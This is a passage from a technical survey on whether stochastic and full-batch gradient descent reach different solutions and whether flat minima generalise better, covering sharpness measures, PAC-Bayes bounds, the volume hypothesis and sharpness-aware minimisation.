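Their account conflicts with the earlier experiments in two places. First, Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law for the gap across networks and step sizes. Second, the equation for x simply adds noise to the gradient, so Gaussian noise with enough variance along the most curved direction should also lower the sharpness. Noise spread equally over all the weights may have failed to do so because it put too little variance in that direction, but Andreyev and Beneventano report that noise with the same covariance as SGD's failed too. The evidence that small batches lower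 the sharpness on these image tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence for either explanation.

### When SGD moves towards sharper solutions

SGD can also end up at a much sharper solution than necessary. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues showed this in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) for a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. The labels are a linear function of the input plus noise, and the noise can be stronger in some outputs than in others. As on the curve ab = 1, scaling one matrix up and the next down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, so the minima include solutions with arbitrarily high curvature.

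Xu and colleagues analysed the modified loss with the squared batch gradients, rather than the motion of SGD itself. They found that, as the step size goes to zero, this loss selects the minimum of L with the smallest gradient fluctuation, which is the average squared length of the batch gradients. Both the fluctuation and the Hessian trace depend on how sensitive each output is to the weights, but the trace counts every output equally, while the fluctuation weights each output by the variance of its label noise. If the noise is equally strong in every output and uncorrelated between outputs, the fluctuation and the trace are proportional and SGD selects the flattest solution; otherwise it selects a sharper one.

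A network with two inputs, two outputs and two layers shows how this happens. Each output should copy its own input. The first layer multiplies the two inputs by 1/p and 1/q, the second multiplies the results by p and q, and all the other weights are zero. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, and the label noise has variance 1 in the first output and s² in the second, then for batches of one

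fluctuation = 2(p² + s²q²) + (1 + s²)(1/p² + 1/q²)

trace = 2(p² + q²) + 2(1/p² + 1/q²)

When s = 1, the two expressions are identical and are smallest at p = q = 1, where the trace is 8. When s = 10, the fluctuation is smallest at p² ≈ 7.1 and q² ≈ 0.71, where the trace is 18.7. When s = 100, the selected solution has a trace of about 146, although the solution with a trace of 8 still exists.

The sharpening comes from the weight that connects the first hidden unit to the second, noisy output. That weight is zero, but its gradient is the output's noise multiplied by the hidden unit's activity, which is proportional to 1/p, so increasing p shrinks the gradient. Increasing p also makes the first output more sensitive to the first layer's weights. This raises the trace but adds little to the fluctuation, because the first output's labels are nearly noise-free.

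More generally, Xu and colleagues proved that the trace at the selected solution grows at least as fast as the square root of κ and at most in proportion to κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance. They point out that earlier results on label noise allow only one output. With one output, the noise variance cannot differ between outputs, so those results always find a bias towards flatness.

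In experiments with linear networks, small nonlinear networks, a recurrent network and a small transformer, more unequal noise led to a higher trace. In a linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch GD partway through training stopped the trace from rising. This distinguishes the effect from progressive sharpening, which also occurs under GD.

The imbalances in these experiments were often extreme. In one linear network the noise had standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, so κ was 10,000. Xu and colleagues suggest that training language models may involve a comparable imbalance, because a word such as "the" is often easy to predict while nouns and verbs are not, but they trained their transformer on synthetic data, not text.

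The theory also requires the errors to persist. If the network can fit the data exactly, every minimum has zero fluctuation, so the theory does not determine which one training will favour, though the stability condition still excludes the sharpest. Because the theory includes only the leading effect of small steps, it omits the edge of stability. A large step size would still cap the curvature, and Xu and colleagues accept that it might strongly suppress the movement towards sharper solutions.

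## Whether full-batch and stochastic gradient descent find different solutions

Small batches usually lower the curvature in image classification, so training with small and large batches should end at different weights. Different weights do not necessarily mean different accuracy on new data, but practitioners had long suspected that large batches do worse. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, measured the difference in accuracy and attributed it to curvature.

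### The large-batch generalisation gap

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set. They repeated each run from five random starting points, training until the loss stopped improving. Even the large batches were not full batches. On CIFAR-10, a large batch held 5,000 images and had a little less than a quarter of the gradient noise of a batch of 256.

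"On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning" searches a small box around the final weights for the highest loss, because the Hessian's eigenvalues would have taken too much computation. Each weight w can move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1). The score is the rise from the loss at the centre to the highest loss found, as a percentage of 1 plus the loss at the centre. When the training loss is near zero, a score of 100 means that the loss rises by at most about 1 within the box.

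| Network and data | Test accuracy, batches of 256 | Test accuracy, batches of 10% | Score, batches of 256 | Score, batches of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925 |
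| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Test accuracy was 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower with the large batches. Average training accuracy was always above 98%, so a failure to fit the training data explains little of the difference. The large-batch networks' scores were 9 to 223 times as high as those of the small-batch networks, but larger increases did not reliably accompany larger losses of accuracy. The score rose 167-fold on MNIST, where accuracy fell by 0.2 points, but only ninefold for the shallow CIFAR-100 network, which lost 3.1 points.

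When Keskar and colleagues varied the batch size, test accuracy dropped steeply above about 500 examples for the shallow CIFAR-10 network and about 15,000 for the speech network. They proposed that gradient noise pushes the weights out of sharp basins but becomes too weak to do so above some batch size. Large-batch runs that began after a few epochs of small-batch training still ended in sharp basins and gained no accuracy.

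### Longer training and better tuning

Elad Hoffer, Itay Hubara and Daniel Soudry offered a different explanation in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017). Training schedules usually count passes through the data, and a pass contains fewer updates when the batches are larger, so a large-batch run makes fewer updates before each cut in the step size. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), the three could eliminate the gap by adapting the number of updates. The survey also reports that Priya Goyal and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, with batches of up to 8,192 images and lost no accuracy. They increased the step size in proportion to the batch size and began each run with smaller steps.

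A batch of 8,192 is still under 1% of ImageNet, and other groups could not close the performance gap between full-batch GD and SGD. *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) lists several such attempts. In one, a significant gap remained after a grid search for the best step size. In another, Yang You and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no tuning lets full-batch GD match SGD's performance, even in very long runs.

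### Full-batch training that matches SGD

Geiping and colleagues then produced a counterexample. They started from a well-tuned SGD routine for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. With batches of 128 images it took 117,000 steps over 300 epochs and classified 95.70% of the validation images correctly. With the same settings but all 50,000 training images in every step, the network took only 300 steps and reached 75.42%. They closed the gap by changing the full-batch routine in stages:

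| Full-batch routine, each row adding to the one above | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD's settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with a gentler step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty, blocks of 128 images | 3,000 | 94.70% |
| Gradient penalty, blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 94.97% |
| Doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.68% |

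The gentler schedule raised the step size to 0.4 over the first 400 steps and then lowered it gradually to 0.1. Since Geiping and colleagues changed both the schedule and the length of training, the 12-point gain could come from either change.

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit, here 0.25, so it acts like a smaller step size wherever the gradient is large. It did not remove the loss spikes that come with the edge of stability, but it let training continue with a reasonably large step size. At this stage the training loss was about as low as SGD's, so the remaining gap of 1.85 points was a difference in generalisation.

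The gradient penalty, which Smith and colleagues had derived for SGD, is the average squared length of the batch gradients. Geiping and colleagues divided the training set into fixed blocks, computed a gradient for each and added the penalty to the loss explicitly. Adding the same penalty to SGD hardly changed its accuracy, from 95.70% to 95.81%, as one would expect if SGD already has the bias that the penalty supplies.

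The final figure of 95.68% has a standard deviation of 0.09 over five runs. With the same settings, full-batch training also did slightly better than SGD on two larger residual networks and a DenseNet. With a different clipping limit, it reached 93.91% on VGG-16, an older design, compared with 94.42% for SGD.

These runs were still partly random, because the routine randomly flipped and cropped the images in every epoch. Geiping and colleagues removed this randomness by generating ten altered copies of each image in advance and training on this fixed set. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy, and SGD on the same images reached 95.20%. Without altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its usual settings and 90.07% with twice the step size.

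### Whether noise is unnecessary or only replaceable

As a counterexample, the experiment refutes the claim that networks need random batches to generalise well, but it doesn't show that plain GD and SGD reach equivalent solutions. The penalty added to the loss comes from a theory of what mini-batching does, and computing it requires separate gradients for small blocks of images, which plain GD averages together. This suggests that mini-batching has a useful bias and that an explicit penalty can imitate it.

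This bias accounts for only a small part of the original difference. Longer training and clipping, neither of which depends on how the data are divided, closed 18.4 points of the 20.3-point gap. The last 1.8 points came with the penalty and the doubled step size.

Randomness itself seems to matter even less. When Geiping and colleagues trained with SGD using the same batches in the same order every epoch, accuracy fell only from 95.70% to 95.25%. They traced most of this drop to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each image's signals using averages over its batch. With a substitute that does not depend on the batch, accuracy was 94.44% in a fixed order and 94.55% with reshuffling, a difference within the spread between runs. This agrees with Smith and colleagues' theory. Adding random noise to the full gradient did not make up for the lack of batches. One kind of noise lowered accuracy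 from a baseline of 75.42% to 61.41%, and another raised it to only 79.25%.

Two solutions can also differ despite having equal accuracy, since two networks can each get 4% of the images wrong but fail on different ones. The study's evidence about curvature consists of plots of the loss along a random direction, which show a sharp valley after unmodified full-batch training and a valley resembling SGD's after full-batch training with all the modifications.

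### Networks found without gradients

The solutions that SGD and GD find might also generalise well for a reason unrelated to either optimiser. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this with optimisers that use no gradients. The simplest, guess and check, redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. It has no step size, gradient noise or path through the landscape, so any tendency to find solutions that generalise well must come from the network's design and the distribution from which the weights are drawn.

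Chiang and colleagues found test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there were very few training examples. They proposed the volume hypothesis: among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that do not. In a toy example, they deliberately trained networks to fit 11 training points but fail on five test points. Ordinary SGD does not find such solutions because, according to the volume hypothesis, they are rare. The hypothesis concerns the total volume of all the fitting weights that generalise well, not how flat the loss is around any one of them.

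Guess and check becomes impractical as the training set grows. If each of 32 labels from two classes were an independent coin toss, about one attempt in four billion would fit them all. The number of attempts needed also rises quickly with the number of examples and classes for real networks, even though their guesses are not independent.

Chiang and colleagues' result is disputed even for small training sets. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared guess and check with SGD using batches of two. With up to 32 training examples, the randomly drawn networks generalised worse than those trained with SGD. Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues initialised the networks and normalised the loss.

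In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, without having to draw random weights until some fit the training data. They applied it to three small networks with weights of +1 or −1, using training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. The advantage of gradient training over a typical network that fits the training data generally shrank as the training set grew. If this trend continues, the choice of optimiser would matter less for large training sets, but 600 images and about 150,000 weights are far below the scale of a language model.

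The volume hypothesis also has some theoretical support. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) considered a network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit n training examples. They assumed that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, already explains the data. It can be embedded in the large network in a huge number of ways, so the fitting weights that behave like the small network fill a large volume. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the probability of a wrong prediction is then at most wdWD/n. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, wdWD is 300,000, whereas the large network has about nine million weights. A version of the bound still holds if some of the training labels are wrong. These results show that a method with no preference among the fitting solutions could still generalise, but not that SGD picks its solutions uniformly.

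### A convex problem in which GD overfits

Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, proved that the two methods can differ greatly. For convex losses, SGD needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to bring the expected loss on new data within ε of the best possible. Amir and colleagues constructed a problem in which GD, after the same number of steps, can overfit so badly that its error on new data does not shrink with ε. GD needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps to match SGD. With ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, that is 100 million steps for GD and 10,000 for SGD. Adding a regulariser to the training loss makes essentially no difference.

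The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that such a convex problem exists, but this is little evidence about the losses that come from real images or text. The mechanism that Keskar and colleagues proposed also cannot explain the result, because the minima of a convex loss form one connected region, with no separate sharp and flat basins.

The usual guarantee for SGD in this setting assumes that each step uses a fresh example, whereas GD reuses the same training set at every step, so the comparison is partly between new and repeated data. On CIFAR-10, where SGD also went over the data hundreds of times, full-batch training instead matched SGD in a thirty-ninth as many steps, with the help of a regulariser.

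### Training that sees each example once

In one-pass training no example appears twice, so each batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss on new data. Language-model pre-training is usually close to this. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared batch sizes with and without repeated data. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. They also trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on web text, and an image network on ImageNet, where ten epochs with altered images stood in for a single pass.

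When the data repeated, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first but levelled off early, and small batches eventually overtook them. In one-pass training, large batches were better throughout at the same number of steps. One-pass training leaves no room for overfitting, but that alone did not guarantee this result. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, still helped in the one-pass runs, so any regularising effect of small batches might have helped too.

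Vyas and colleagues suggested that SGD follows the path of gradient descent with some jitter around it, which they called the golden path hypothesis. The alternative is that noise leads training to a different kind of solution. To test this, they trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences and switched to 512 after 2,880 steps. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start, shifted later in time. If the noise had led training to a different kind of solution, reducing it should not have brought the loss onto that curve.

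They then compared the networks' predictions. On CIFAR-5m, they trained one network with batches of 512 throughout and another with batches of 32 for the first 1,500 of 12,000 steps, then 512. The two networks' class probabilities soon differed by only about as much as those of two networks trained with batches of 512 throughout from different random starting weights. The test on web text gave a similar result.

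These tests rule out a lasting difference in what the networks compute, at least in these two settings. They would miss an effect that lasts only as long as the noise, because every comparison comes after the switch. They also provide no evidence about curvature. Vyas and colleagues note that the hypothesis fails if one compares the weights directly, partly because units in a layer can swap places without changing the output.

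In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 million active weights on 600 million tokens at each batch size they tested, from 1 to 4,096 sequences, and tuned the optimiser separately for each size. If they had fixed the number of steps instead, a run with batches of 512 would have used eight times as much text as one with batches of 64. All four optimisers they tried did best with batches of one sequence.

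Other researchers had found small batches worse for language models, and Marek and colleagues traced one such result to Adam's β₂ setting. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients and multiplies the old value by β₂ at every step. At the common value of 0.95, the weight of a past gradient halves about every 14 steps. That is about 7,000 sequences with batches of 512 but only 14 with batches of one, too few for a reliable average. Marek and colleagues instead keep the half-life constant in tokens, which means raising β₂ to 0.9999 for batches of one. When they repeated the earlier experiment with this correction, batches of 16 and 32 did as well as batches of 128 and 256.

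They also trained a model with 1.3 billion weights, on which plain SGD with batches of one and no momentum matched AdamW with batches of 512. They tried four step sizes for SGD but used published default settings for AdamW, so this does not show that SGD would match a tuned AdamW. At 124 million weights, where they tuned the step size of every optimiser, SGD was slightly worse.

Marek and colleagues explain the advantage of small batches without reference to flat minima. For the same amount of text, small batches allow many short steps, while large batches require fewer, longer ones. Longer steps are less reliable because the slope at the current weights predicts the loss less accurately further away. This is compatible with the golden path hypothesis, since both accounts explain the effect of batch size by how efficiently training proceeds.

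### Noise, step size or tuning

One could conclude from these comparisons that noise matters, that step size matters, or that any gap is an artefact of tuning.

The case for noise is strongest when the training data are repeated, since Vyas and colleagues found that small batches then reached a lower test loss. But on CIFAR-5m and web text they used the same step size for every batch size, and a larger step size might have helped the large batches. The penalty in the full-batch experiment is better evidence, because it raised accuracy by 1.1 points with the step size unchanged and the training loss already as low as SGD's. This suggests that differences between batch gradients have an effect, and those differences need not be random.

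Step size can matter more than the choice between GD and SGD. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, doubling the step size raised SGD's accuracy by 5.8 points, and the tuned methods then differed by only 0.9 points. In full-batch training with data augmentation, doubling the step size helped only when the penalty was present. But Geiping and colleagues set the penalty's weight in proportion to the step size, as the theory prescribes, so both doubled together and the gain could have come from either.

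Tuning explains most of the 20-point gap on CIFAR-10 and at least one of the reported failures of small batches in language models. The claim that tuning explains every gap is hard to refute, because better settings might always exist. Marek and colleagues found that training with a batch size of one came close to its best loss over a wide range of settings, while large batches needed precise ones. Tuning both with equal effort will therefore tend to favour small batches. A comparison between RLVR and SFT can have the same problem, because settings that suit one method may handicap the other.

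## Whether low curvature makes a solution generalise

Keskar and colleagues found that small batches can lower both the curvature and the test error, but the batch size could affect each independently. The oldest theoretical reason to expect a causal link between curvature and test error concerns how precisely the weights have to be specified.

### Fewer digits per weight

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that a network at a flat minimum is simple because its weights need only a short description. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) credits them with the first formal version of the idea that flat minima generalise better. In a direction with curvature λ, an error of up to √(2ε/λ) in the weights raises the loss by at most about ε. Dividing the curvature by four doubles the tolerable error, so the description needs one fewer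 bit for that direction.

A network with a short description is less likely to fit the training data by luck, because few networks have short descriptions. At most 2ᵏ networks have a description of k bits. For any one of them, chosen before seeing the data, the probability that its error rate on n training examples is more than t below its true error rate is at most exp(−2nt²). The probability that this happens to at least one of the 2ᵏ networks is at most 2ᵏ times that bound. With high probability, the true error rate of every such network therefore exceeds its training error rate by at most about √(0.35k/n). With 50,000 examples, this limit is about 8 percentage points for a description of 1,000 bits and 26 points for one of 10,000 bits.

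### The PAC-Bayes bound

The PAC-Bayes bound (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") uses random noise where the older argument used rounding. It applies to a probability distribution Q over networks, such as the one produced by adding independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each of the trained weights w.

The proof starts from a distribution P over weights that does not depend on the training data, such as the same noise around the starting weights w₀. Let G be a network's true error rate minus its error rate on the n training examples. For networks drawn from P, G is rarely much larger than 1/√n. More exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data, the average of exp(2nG²) over P is at most 2√n/δ.

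The cloud Q does depend on the data, so the next step is to get from P to Q. For any quantity φ,

average of φ over Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^φ over P)

where KL(Q‖P) is the KL divergence, a measure of how far Q is from P. Setting φ = 2nG², and using the fact that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, gives

average true error over Q ≤ average training error over Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

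When P and Q have the same noise, the divergence is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²), so more noise makes the last term smaller. But noise also raises the training loss. Near a minimum, the rise is about ½σ² times the Hessian trace, so if the trace is a quarter as large, σ can be twice as large for the same rise in loss. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and weights that have moved a distance of 10 from w₀, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the divergence from 5,000 to 1,250 and the last term from 0.22 to 0.11.

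The bound gives a real but limited argument for flatness. High curvature only weakens the bound, and a network with a weak bound may still generalise well. The bound also depends on how far the weights have moved. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, note that flatness bounds for general networks typically also include the size or number of the weights.

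*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) distinguishes PAC-Bayes bounds from stability bounds, which cover the minima where training with a large step size can settle. Stability bounds are strong for a two-layer network with a single input and squared loss, where flat solutions provably cannot overfit, according to *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* The same paper finds that the relationship is less straightforward for logistic loss. The guarantees are much weaker with many inputs, as the title of *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* indicates.

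A network that tolerates small changes to its weights may also tolerate small changes to its input, and so give similar answers to similar inputs. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix, so a small change to the input has the same effect as a suitable small change to that matrix. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) builds on earlier work that used this relationship to derive generalisation bounds. Those bounds assume that the training inputs cover the distribution well enough for new inputs to lie near them.

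### The same function at any curvature

Along the curve ab = 1, the sharpness grows without limit while the function, and so its error on new data, stays the same. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that this happens in all networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which keep positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights into a layer of ReLUs by a positive number k and dividing the weights out of it by k leaves the function unchanged. The Hessian block for the incoming weights shrinks by a factor of k², and the block for the outgoing weights grows by the same factor. Any such network that generalises well therefore has an equivalent with arbitrarily high sharpness.

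Other measures of flatness fail too. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured flatness by the size of the connected region in which the loss stays nearly constant. For the two-weight loss, that region is a band around the curve. The band becomes ever thinner but has infinite area, so all minima are equally flat by this measure. Keskar and colleagues used the highest loss within a small distance of the weights, but at (0.1, 10) a move of 0.1 can set a to zero, which makes the network output zero for every input.

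Dinh and colleagues also considered general changes of variable. For example, replacing a weight w with v³ and training v instead multiplies the curvature at a minimum by (3v²)², which is 144 at w = 8 and 0.56 at w = 1/8. Two minima at these weights that were equally sharp now differ in curvature by a factor of 256, though the model's predictions have not changed.

The objection shows that high curvature is not enough to make a network generalise badly. It gives no example of a flat network that generalises badly, and it doesn't settle whether curvature predicts test error among the networks that training finds. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, consider the rescaled networks artificial and think SGD would be unlikely to reach them. Rescaling the weights also leaves the PAC-Bayes bound unchanged if P and Q are rescaled with them, because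 the divergence between P and Q stays the same. The bound is worse at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1) because every weight is given equal noise.

### Measures that rescaling cannot change

In 2021, Jungmin Kwon and colleagues proposed one fix, a measure called adaptive sharpness, which changes each weight in proportion to its size. Its local version multiplies each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights involved before taking the largest eigenvalue. On the curve ab = 1, the diagonal entries b² and a² both become a²b² = 1 and the off-diagonal entries stay at 1, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at every point.

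Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that the main rescalings in residual networks and transformers don't change adaptive sharpness, but it still depends on how confident the network is. Once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its outputs drives both the cross-entropy loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero without changing any classification. Normalising the outputs before measuring sharpness removes this effect. More general changes of variable, such as adding a constant to a weight, still alter adaptive sharpness. Miyagawa takes a more systematic approach, treating all weights related by a symmetry as one point and measuring flatness between such points.

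Another fix is to measure the volume of the weights that fit the training data as the probability of drawing them from a fixed distribution. This probability is finite, and it stays the same under any change of variable if the distribution changes accordingly. Volumes can differ enormously in high dimensions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that a minimum twice as flat along each of N weights has 2ᴺ times the volume. In the tests it describes, networks trained on deliberately wrong labels ended in minima of much smaller volume. This result is consistent with the volume hypothesis, but it does not rule out flatter minima that training never finds.

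Volume also gives a PAC-Bayes bound that does not use the Hessian. If p is the probability that random weights fit the training data, and Q is the distribution of random weights that do, then Q has zero training error and its divergence from the distribution of all random weights is ln(1/p). Even for p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound on the error rate with 50,000 examples is about 15%. *Position: Many Generalization Measures for Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2025) reports that a bound of this type tracked how test error varied with the difficulty and size of the dataset. However, such a bound does not depend on the optimiser, so it cannot explain a difference between GD and SGD.

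Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. If V(ε) shrinks like ε^μ as ε goes to zero, up to logarithmic factors, then μ is the solution's local learning coefficient. If the loss is curved in k directions around a minimum and constant in all others, μ = k/2. Around the curve ab = 1, the band of weights with loss within ε of the minimum has width proportional to √ε, so μ = ½ everywhere on the curve. A smooth, invertible change of variables only multiplies V(ε) by a roughly constant factor, so it leaves μ unchanged.

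The coefficient μ can also be used where the Hessian contains no information. For example, the loss (ab − 1)⁴ has a zero Hessian at every minimum, but μ is ¼. *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) uses a different definition of flatness, under which (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are the only flat minima of this loss. The drawback of the invariance is that μ ignores the size of the curvature, so a direction with curvature 0.001 counts as much as one with curvature 1,000.

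The coefficient comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. In that theory, a Bayesian learner's excess loss on new data is about μ/n, where μ is the corresponding coefficient for the whole landscape and n is the number of training examples. The result does not apply directly to a single network trained by SGD, because a Bayesian learner averages over all weights according to how well they fit the data.

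*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026), a preprint, proposes that generalisation depends on "weakness" rather than on the loss landscape. Weakness is the volume of possible completions that are compatible with the learned function, so a weak function is, roughly, one that leaves many possibilities open. It depends only on the function a network computes, so reparametrisation cannot change it. Among 100 networks with identical architecture and training on MNIST, the correlation between weakness and generalisation was 0.374. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it was 0.384.

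These correlations are modest, and on MNIST sharpness also had a correlation of −0.226 with generalisation, the sign that the flat-minima idea predicts. The author argues that sharpness cannot be a cause, partly because the advantage linked to batch size shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 training examples to 0.02% with 60,000. This doesn't follow, because any preference among solutions matters less when more data narrow down the choice, whether or not the preference is causal.

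### Correlations across trained networks

In 2020, Yiding Jiang and colleagues carried out a systematic comparison on a large set of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the correlation that Jiang's group found between sharpness and generalisation as strong. They also mention a criticism by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues, who argued that Jiang's protocol can hide failures and that a measure should be required to hold across different settings.

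Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested larger and more recent networks. They mostly measured adaptive sharpness, the highest loss they could reach by changing every weight by up to a small fraction of its size. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training data, and reported rank correlations between sharpness and test error, which are positive when sharper networks tend to do worse.

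| Networks | Number | Correlation of adaptive sharpness with error |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Close to zero or negative |
| CLIP, an image model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72, including the original | No useful prediction on ImageNet; negative on three shifted versions |
| BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 50 | At most 0.04, sometimes slightly negative |

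The models' errors varied widely, so a lack of variation does not explain the lack of correlation. Test error among the vision transformers ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The BERT models differed only in their random seeds and did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but on one set of sentences designed so that shortcuts fail, their errors ranged from about 45% to 95%. Sharpness did not distinguish the models that had learned a shortcut from those that had not.

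Among fine-tuned CLIP models, the flattest tended to do worst on unfamiliar images such as drawings. A plausible explanation is that the larger step sizes that led to flatter solutions also changed more of the features CLIP had learned from a far larger dataset, and those features had made it robust to such images.

To check whether the dataset size or the choice of transformers was responsible, Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among the ResNets, sharpness correlated strongly with test error within groups that used the same data augmentation, but across groups the correlations were weak or negative (0.30 and −0.36). The transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups, and without normalised outputs the correlation was −0.68. Sharpness did correlate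 with the step size, which can help or harm generalisation depending on the task.

A small model shows why no measure of sharpness can work for all data. Let each coefficient βᵢ of a linear predictor be a product uᵢvᵢ of two weights. With suitable scaling and idealised inputs, the average-case adaptive sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the worst-case version is the largest of those values. Both measures equal 1 for the predictor (1, 0, 0, 0). For (½, ½, ½, ½), the sum is 2 and the maximum is ½, so the two measures rank the predictors in opposite orders. The sum suits tasks in which few inputs matter, and the maximum suits tasks in which all of them do. Even with the right measure for the task, the correlation with test loss across 200 trained models was about 0.8.

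### Sharpness-aware minimisation

A correlation can reflect a shared cause, so a more direct test is to change the curvature and see whether the test error follows. Pierre Foret and colleagues designed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to lower both. In its ideal form, SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

min over w of max over ‖d‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + d)

At a minimum, the inner maximum is about L(w) + ½ρ²S, where S is the sharpness. Computing this maximum exactly would be too slow, so SAM takes one step of length ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights:

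w ← w − η∇L(w + ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖)

This takes two gradient computations per update. On the two-weight loss, the uphill step increases the size of the residual by about ρ√S, even right next to the curve of minima. Each update therefore shrinks the imbalance a² − b² by a fraction of at least about 2ηρ², or 0.2% for η = ρ = 0.1, so SAM drives the weights towards the flattest point without label noise. However, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Can Hallucinate Minimizers* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025) proved that SAM can stall where the gradient at the uphill point is zero but the gradient at the original weights is not.

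SAM often improves test accuracy. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes SAM and a weight-averaging method as improvements over both SGD and adaptive optimisers, and researchers have since tried SAM in language-model pre-training and reinforcement learning. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds, using the same starting weights and data order for each method. They measured sharpness with the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, which don't change when the layers are rescaled. A higher value of either measure means a sharper solution, despite the name "relative flatness".

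| Training | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Data augmentation | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Data augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

SAM raised accuracy by 7.4 points without augmentation and 2.2 points with it, but the solutions became sharper. On TinyImageNet, however, SAM raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm.

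Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. They trained small networks to separate two circles of points, one inside the other. The closer together the circles were, the sharper the trained networks were, though all classified every test point correctly. This fits the finding in *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021) that wide minima form around solutions with large margins. Training on random labels also made the networks sharper, so a sharp solution may indicate either memorisation or a task that requires a tight boundary.

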